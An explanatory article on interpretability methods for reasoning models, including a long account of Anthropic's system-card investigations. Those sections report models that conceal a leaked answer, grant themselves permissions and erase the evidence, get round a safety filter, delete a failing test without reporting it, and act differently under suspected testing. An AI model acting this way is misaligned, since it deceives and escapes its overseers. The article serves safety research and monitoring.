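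A large d also doesn't mean that the inserted words activate a feature as strongly as reasoning does. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, inserting the words into web text raised the median activation from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on mathematical reasoning. The average rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning, but a minority of very high activations probably accounts for much of that rise.

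The selection method may also have favoured features that detect particular words. Taking the maximum over 64 tokens gives a high score to a feature that peaks sharply on one word, whereas a change of plan can take several sentences.

Token concentration, a separate measure that doesn't require changing any text, is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. In the first three models, 30–52% of the selected features got more than half of their activation from these tokens on mathematics, and 63–78% did on general questions.

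A feature with low concentration can still depend on words, since it may be active on a wide range of tokens but easy to activate with three of them. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, only 32% of features had high concentration on mathematics, but inserting words had at least a small effect on 90%.

### Why an SAE might keep the word and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the model's vector for a moment of reasoning has two parts:

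h = a·v₁ + b·g

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always has the same direction v₁. The second part, g, is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from case to case and spreads across many directions. An L1 penalty with weight λ sets activations smaller than λ/2 to zero and reduces the others by λ/2.

Suppose the cue has size 3 and the rest of the reasoning also has a total length of 3, spread evenly over 100 directions. Each of these directions then has a size of 0.3, because √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. If λ/2 is 0.5, the cue keeps an activation of 2.5 and the other 100 activations become zero, so the SAE loses the rest of the reasoning even though it was as large as the cue. This differs from absorption, where a narrow feature replaces a general one.

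The result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If every change of mind added the same direction to the vector, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps a word's. The calculation therefore shows how SAEs could come to favour words over reasoning, but the experiments are needed to test whether this happens.

### Rewording the reasoning

Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the features that passed the injection test in the first three models. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what activated each feature and then wrote two kinds of candidate counterexample. The first was text that contained no reasoning but was expected to activate the feature. It counted if the activation exceeded half of the feature's highest value on the reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had strongly activated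 the feature, and it counted if the activation fell below 5% of that highest value.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on a first-person plan for dividing 17 sweets between two children. It was inactive on a paraphrase that set out the same division without "I need" or "I should", but active on bookshelf assembly instructions that used those phrases. Gemini interpreted the feature as detecting the style of someone announcing their next steps.

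This example is less clear-cut than the verdict suggests. The bookshelf text describes working out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is simple reasoning. The paraphrase about sweets gives a solution without describing any planning. A feature for first-person planning would behave exactly this way. It would be more than a word detector, even though it fails the researchers' definition.

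The search was also a strict test for features to pass. Gemini could write up to 50 candidates of each kind and needed only three successes of each to stop early. Tian and colleagues found that even features with clear meanings miss some texts that should activate them. Running the same search on features for ordinary topics, such as bridges, would show how many of them pass.

### What steering and word tests can establish

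Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of their three highest-ranked features. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations, but some of the falls are large. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering may have damaged the model's ability to answer at all. These results don't contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues found, because the model, SAE and features were all different.

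Even a reliable gain from steering wouldn't show that a feature represents reasoning. Suppose a feature only makes the model more likely to write "wait". After writing it, the model may check its work because checking usually follows "wait" in its training data. Amplifying the feature would then lengthen the reasoning and might improve the answer, but the checking would depend on other parts of the model.

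A feature that depends on particular words can still be relevant to reasoning. When Galichin and colleagues prevented the model from writing any of their ten reasoning words, its accuracy on single attempts at AIME 2024 fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning ten random words lowered it only to 48.6%. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 41.9% with the reasoning words banned and to 48.5% with random words banned. The reasoning words seem to help the model reach the right answer, so a feature that leads it to write them could be an important cause of that answer.

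Token injection tests what activates a feature, so it can't detect what the feature does to later text. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that mix words with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

### Reconsidering that changes nothing

Even a feature that tracks reconsidering perfectly might not help explain the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the written reasoning of three models after each sentence and made each model answer immediately. They kept only cases where the full reasoning had made the model much more confident in its answer.

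Usually, one sentence brought the model to its final answer well before the reasoning ended. A Gemma 4 model often reached this point after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The later text often included sentences questioning or rechecking the answer, but these had little or no effect on it. A bright "reconsidering" cell in this later text might be an accurate label for the wording without showing anything about why the model gave that answer.

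The models' internal vectors contain information about whether the answer has settled. For gpt-oss-20b, a small classifier trained on these vectors identified the point where the answer settled to within two sentences in 92% of cases on MATH-500. The classifier could combine information from the whole vector and from several sentences, so its accuracy doesn't mean any single SAE feature tracks whether the answer has settled.

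### Checking a feature on a given map

A reader can test whether a feature depends on the wording by rewording the response and running the model and the SAE again on the whole text. In the bridge example, "However, that was the Bay Bridge" could become "I was thinking of the Bay Bridge". The feature's peak may move to another token, so it's best to compare its maximum activation over the passage. The new version has to keep the change of mind as well as the facts. "The bridge opened in 1937, a year after the Bay Bridge" would be a poor test because it keeps only the facts. Several rewordings are better than one, since a feature may fail to activate on a single text by chance.

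One test is to insert a feature's trigger words elsewhere and see whether it activates. The words can come from the brightest cells in the feature's row and from its strongest examples. "Wait" is a good candidate for any backtracking feature. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), "wait" accounts for 87% of the matches in a count of phrases that signal a reversal, so a feature that detected only this word would look like a backtracking feature most of the time. Inserting unrelated words in the same places shows whether the disruption alone changes the activation.

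Wang and colleagues combined both checks in their study of passage-level SAEs. They chose one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning and set its threshold so that at most 5% of unrelated texts would exceed it. They then tested the features on rewritten texts, some with the reasoning but not the cue words and others with the cue words but not the reasoning. This order matters because someone who tries many features on the rewritten texts will probably find one that passes.

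The researchers scored each SAE by averaging its detection rate on texts with reasoning and its rejection rate on misleading texts. Two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. A feature that was never active would score 50%, because it would miss all the reasoning but reject all the misleading texts. Three versions of an SAE trained on whole passages scored 59–64%. The test was especially hard for the token-level SAEs because the researchers built the rewrites around the words that activated those SAEs' features. The results show that cue words can cause errors in token-level SAEs, but not how often this happens in ordinary responses.

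One test is to compare a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question, similar in length and style. If the "reconsidering" row is equally bright in both, it doesn't explain why one is right. If the brightness differs, the comparison should be repeated on other questions, because a feature can be active on a type of problem that the model often gets wrong. This may have happened with the turn-level feature for incorrect puzzle answers.

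Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, trained classifiers that used many features at once to predict whether a reasoning step was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 74.4% with an ordinary token-level SAE and up to 80.6% with SAEs trained on whole steps, compared with 70.5% for a simple baseline. On MATH-500, the best accuracy was 86.9% with token-level SAEs and 86.2% with step-level SAEs, compared with 70.7% for the baseline. The features therefore contain some information about correctness, but a reader may need many rows of a heat map to see it.

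Yang and colleagues infer that language models partly represent whether a step is correct while writing it. But their step-level encoder reads the finished step, so it could be detecting a mistake already visible in the text.

A reader can also use Scalena and colleagues' method by cutting the response just before "However" and making the model answer from there. If the model gives 1936 at that point but 1937 when the response is cut after the correction, the text between the two cuts changed the answer. If it already gives 1937 before "However", it could reach the right year without writing the correction.

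## Reading feature maps of real transcripts

Safety researchers often have to work backwards from a long transcript to explain why a model did something unexpected. These transcripts weren't designed as tests, and nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a set of such cases in detail. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners because its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders.

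Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It applied the SAE to transcripts from training and from its staff's sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool. The published maps show excerpts with words highlighted for a few features. Each excerpt appears beside the texts that most activate each feature and the output words the feature promotes, so readers can check the feature's label against both. The transcripts come from several early versions of the model, and Anthropic warns that the final version may behave differently.

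### Finding transcripts worth reading

Training produces far more transcripts than people can read, so Anthropic used features to select some of them:

1. Researchers listed concepts of concern, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). An automated system built contrastive pairs of texts for each concept, which the researchers used to find matching features. They added other features that had stood out in earlier investigations.
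2. At intervals during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, they sampled transcripts and took each feature's maximum activation.
3. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline dropped clusters in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
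5. After another filter for worrying behaviour, people read the most concerning clusters.

The last two steps are necessary because the threshold produces many false alarms. If the new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them even when nothing is wrong. With 20 unrelated features, about 18% of transcripts would have at least one flag (1 − 0.99²⁰).

A percentile threshold also works better for rare behaviour than for common behaviour. Suppose the model cheated in 5% of the calibration transcripts and a cheating feature ranked all those transcripts highest. The threshold would then fall among the cheating transcripts, so the feature would flag only about a fifth of similar cheating later.

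In one flagged transcript, the model searched for files that showed how its work would be scored, and eventually found them. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search. In another, the model decided its tools weren't sufficient for a task and went beyond them, while features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active. The features mainly helped to find these transcripts, since a person who read either one would probably have noticed the problem without them.

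Unlike the other examples, the third involves behaviour that looked harmless. A bug had left the model without a tool it needed, so it used a substitute that produced a valid solution. While it considered this plan, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic's concern is that rewarding such a solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding. This concern depends heavily on the label being accurate. If the feature also responds to ordinary apologies or to any departure from instructions, the case is much less worrying.

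Anthropic doesn't report how many flags were false alarms or how much bad behaviour the pipeline missed. It sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline revealed, but never used feature activations directly as a training signal. Penalising a model whenever a deception feature was active might teach it to deceive without activating the feature, which would make the feature useless for monitoring.

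### A leaked answer

In one Claude Code session, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing what had happened. It also widened the confidence interval around the number, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

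| What the model did | Features that were active |
|---|---|
| Wrote the search | none of concern |
| Saw the answer | cheating, possessing privileged information |
| Noted that it had the data | "point of no return" |
| Reasoned that its actions were unintentional | rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| Chose the confidence interval | avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

Anthropic takes the lack of concerning features during the search as a sign that the leak was a genuine accident. Inactive features are usually weak evidence, but the evidence is stronger here because the SAE had features for cheating and concealment that became active later in the same session. It would be stronger still if the cheating features were active in a session where the model made a similar search on purpose.

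The features that became active later add less to what the transcript already shows. By the time the model chose the interval, it was already writing about how to make its answer look plausible. Features for avoiding suspicion might be active on any text about that subject, no matter who wrote it, and the model's words and actions are enough to show that it hid the leak.

The features for excuses are harder to interpret because they may be active on excuses in general, including honest ones. Anthropic suggests that the model regarded its explanation as somewhat disingenuous. But if the search was an accident, the model's description of the access as unintentional was accurate.

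A map is more informative when it differs from the text. In another session, the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and arranged for the evidence to disappear. In a code comment, it gave a plausible, harmless reason for this clean-up. Features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the code, which is a reason to doubt the comment.

Even then, a feature may represent what the model is doing rather than how it judges the action. In a third session, a safety filter blocked part of the model's code, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the plan mentioned none of these. Other evidence from the model's vectors suggested that it considered the plan legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features represented the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

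### "Performing contentment"

The system card also examines the model's possible welfare. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending, and measured emotion in the answers in two ways. One used emotion vectors, which are directions that researchers derive from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion. The other used a judge model to score the emotion expressed in the text. The two measures correlated only loosely, at 0.18 to 0.46.

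In some answers, the emotion vectors indicated more negative emotion than the judge found. Anthropic looked at the SAE features in answers where the internal signs of negative emotion were strong, and published a map of one of them. The map highlights the words on which each feature's activation is above the 95th percentile. Features for acting and hypocrisy exceed this threshold where the model describes itself as "fully present", and features for fake smiles and hidden struggle do so where it writes that it doesn't want to perform emotions it doesn't feel.

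Anthropic says that the features don't obviously indicate anything beyond the literal content of the text, which mentions "performing contentment", though a reader could easily conclude that the model was hiding its distress. A feature for faking may be active whether a sentence denies faking an emotion or confesses to it, because both mention faking.

To help separate these explanations, one could put the same sentences in a person's diary and run the model on it. If the features are just as active, they probably reflect the subject of the text. One could also look at answers in which the model describes itself as content without mentioning acting or hiding. High activations there would be harder to explain by the wording, but they wouldn't establish that the model feels anything. Anthropic doesn't treat its emotion measurements as evidence for or against subjective experience.

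The caption doesn't specify whether the percentile is calculated from the words of this answer or from a large collection of other texts. If it is calculated from this answer, the brightest 5% of words are highlighted even when the feature is weak throughout. If it is calculated from other texts, the feature is unusually strong on a highlighted word compared with those texts.

The leaked answer is a stronger case because the model did conceal what it had seen, which fits the features. The answer about contentment includes no action that could confirm or contradict the map.

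### When amplifying a feature has the opposite effect

If a row labelled "unsafe and risky code" is bright while a model does something unsafe, the feature may have encouraged the action, and strengthening it would then be expected to make things worse. Anthropic tested this on a session in which the model lacked credentials it needed. When the model reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then began an increasingly intrusive search for credentials. The feature was active at several points and peaked at one of the most intrusive steps.

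Strongly amplifying the feature greatly reduced the search, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing it also reduced the search, because the model didn't consider the risky step and tried to complete the task by ordinary means.

In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common, and stronger amplification then caused refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the idea of an unsafe action and disapproval of it. A little more of the feature brings the action to mind, while a lot more triggers a refusal. With invented numbers, this could look as follows:

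| Feature | Considers the action | Refuses after considering it | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| suppressed | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| unchanged | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| moderately amplified | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| strongly amplified | 90% | 90% | 9% |

The last figure in every row is the share of cases in which the model considers the action and doesn't refuse. Attribution estimates the effect of a small change, so it would probably indicate that the feature promotes the action, while strong steering would indicate that the feature prevents it. Both results would be correct for the changes they cover. The activation map would have the same bright cell in either case, so its colour can't show the direction of the effect.

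Anthropic found modest support for this explanation by comparing the feature's direction with its emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors all represented intense negative emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but the cosine similarity was only 0.13. The steering also added the direction at every token, including those where the feature had been inactive, so it shows how the feature can affect the model's behaviour but not exactly what one bright cell did in the original session.

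Anthropic also tested emotion vectors on real sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and had the model continue. Vectors for calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia, and for careful, perfectionist characters, made it deliberate more and act destructively less often.

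The same pattern appeared without steering. On average, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before comparable moments when the model stopped to think, and negative ones were less active. The result is more convincing because the two experiments agree. Someone who checks a heat map for warning signs only in the rows for anger might therefore miss relevant activity in the rows for calm.

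A feature's effect can also change as training continues. Anthropic found no clear relation between how a feature's activation changed during post-training and the effect of steering it. Tracing bad behaviour to particular features was difficult, but searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour sometimes revealed examples that had reinforced it.

### Translating the vectors into text

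An SAE can describe a vector only with the features on its list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method that uses ordinary sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives the vector h for one token and writes a text z about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the vector:

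h → z → ĥ

Training reduces the average squared error, L = ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average vector. If the error is 0.2 and the average squared distance from h̄ is 0.8, the FVE is 0.75. Always guessing the average vector would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

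The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to smaller errors. Training was unstable when both parts started as plain copies of the model, so the researchers first trained them on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised many texts. The verbalizer learned to write each summary from the vector at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learned to produce that vector from the summary. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

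The reward depends on the reconstruction, not on whether the sentences are true, so a false sentence can survive if it helps the reconstructor or does little harm. The researchers checked for a hidden code between the two parts by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

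Anthropic used this method on the leaked-answer session. When the model saw the answer, the verbalizer produced "I cannot undo seeing this information". When the model chose its confidence interval, the verbalizer's output mentioned cheating and plausible deniability. These outputs agree with the SAE features, but the two methods aren't fully independent because both start from the model's internal vectors. If those vectors mainly reflect suspicious wording, both methods will probably produce suspicious descriptions.

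The verbalizer can also find concepts that the SAE has no feature for. In one training task, the model had instructions to make five failing tests pass without changing the test files. It broke another test, deleted that test, and didn't mention this in its final report. The verbalizer's texts referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never wrote about grading. The SAE had features for self-aware rule-breaking and for illegal or harmful actions, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader. It suspects that the SAE was too small to learn one.

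A heat map of this session would therefore have missed a possible motive. But Anthropic didn't test whether awareness of the grader affected what the model did, so the motive is unproven. The task's instructions also mentioned rewards, so it isn't surprising that the model's vectors contained some information about grading.

### Invented details

The verbalizer's output often contains false claims about the model's input. The output for a rhyme about a hungry rabbit included a quoted line about "Wearing my white jacket" that wasn't in the prompt. The output for a passage on Korean historical records included the name of a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training even as the reconstructions improved.

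Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details. Claims that recurred across several tokens were also more reliable. The researchers then deleted each claim and measured the reconstruction error. The error usually rose more when the deleted claim was true, but this check was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

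Claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check than the claims about the text tested above, which anyone can compare with the original. One approach is to edit the verbalizer's description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a rule in the system prompt rewarded even numbers. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward.

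The verbalizer's text did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's vector at one token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often after this change than after a random one, which is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer. A similar edit that replaced the rabbit in the rhyme with a mouse worked only about half the time.

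NLAs and SAE features can also complement each other. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and rigged a tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this account. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call had more influence on the answer than an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

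The verbalizer's texts also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Because of this timing, the researchers think that the model registered the discrepancy and did not plan to deceive the user.

### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help with a complete investigation. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, because it had learned that reward models favoured them. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these habits.

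According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. The SAEs had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented the flaws in reward models.

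The comparison may have favoured the NLA. Its two parts started as copies of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer may have drawn on some knowledge of the hidden motive already in its weights, as well as on the vector. The SAE was trained only on general text. In an earlier study, agents did succeed with an SAE trained on the misaligned model's own training data. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs for a later layer mentioned the model's habits but not the reward models behind them.

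Even with an NLA, at least 85% of the investigations failed. The method also takes a lot of compute. If each description has 300 tokens, describing every token of a 500-token response means generating 150,000 tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training. An SAE takes much less compute to run, so it makes sense to use features to find suspicious passages and an NLA to examine selected tokens.

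The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also reads concepts from a model's middle layers. It uses one matrix per layer, which researchers calculate by averaging slopes over many tokens. In the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that reduces the influence of noisy tokens. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens.

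### What AI companies use in practice

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on explaining neural networks completely. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

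One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal vectors. Another reason is that recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, have increased the need to find out why a model acted as it did.

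Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems and measuring the results (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Both companies also use probes on their models' vectors to detect misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out that these systems screen for dangerous requests, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and don't address misaligned behaviour by the model.

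Behavioural tests are still central. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists three approaches: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Test results are harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated tests of Mythos Preview, at least 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this suspicion, usually only in its internal vectors. Roughly 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions showed such signs.

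Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company assesses them using evidence that includes interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and tests by outside groups.
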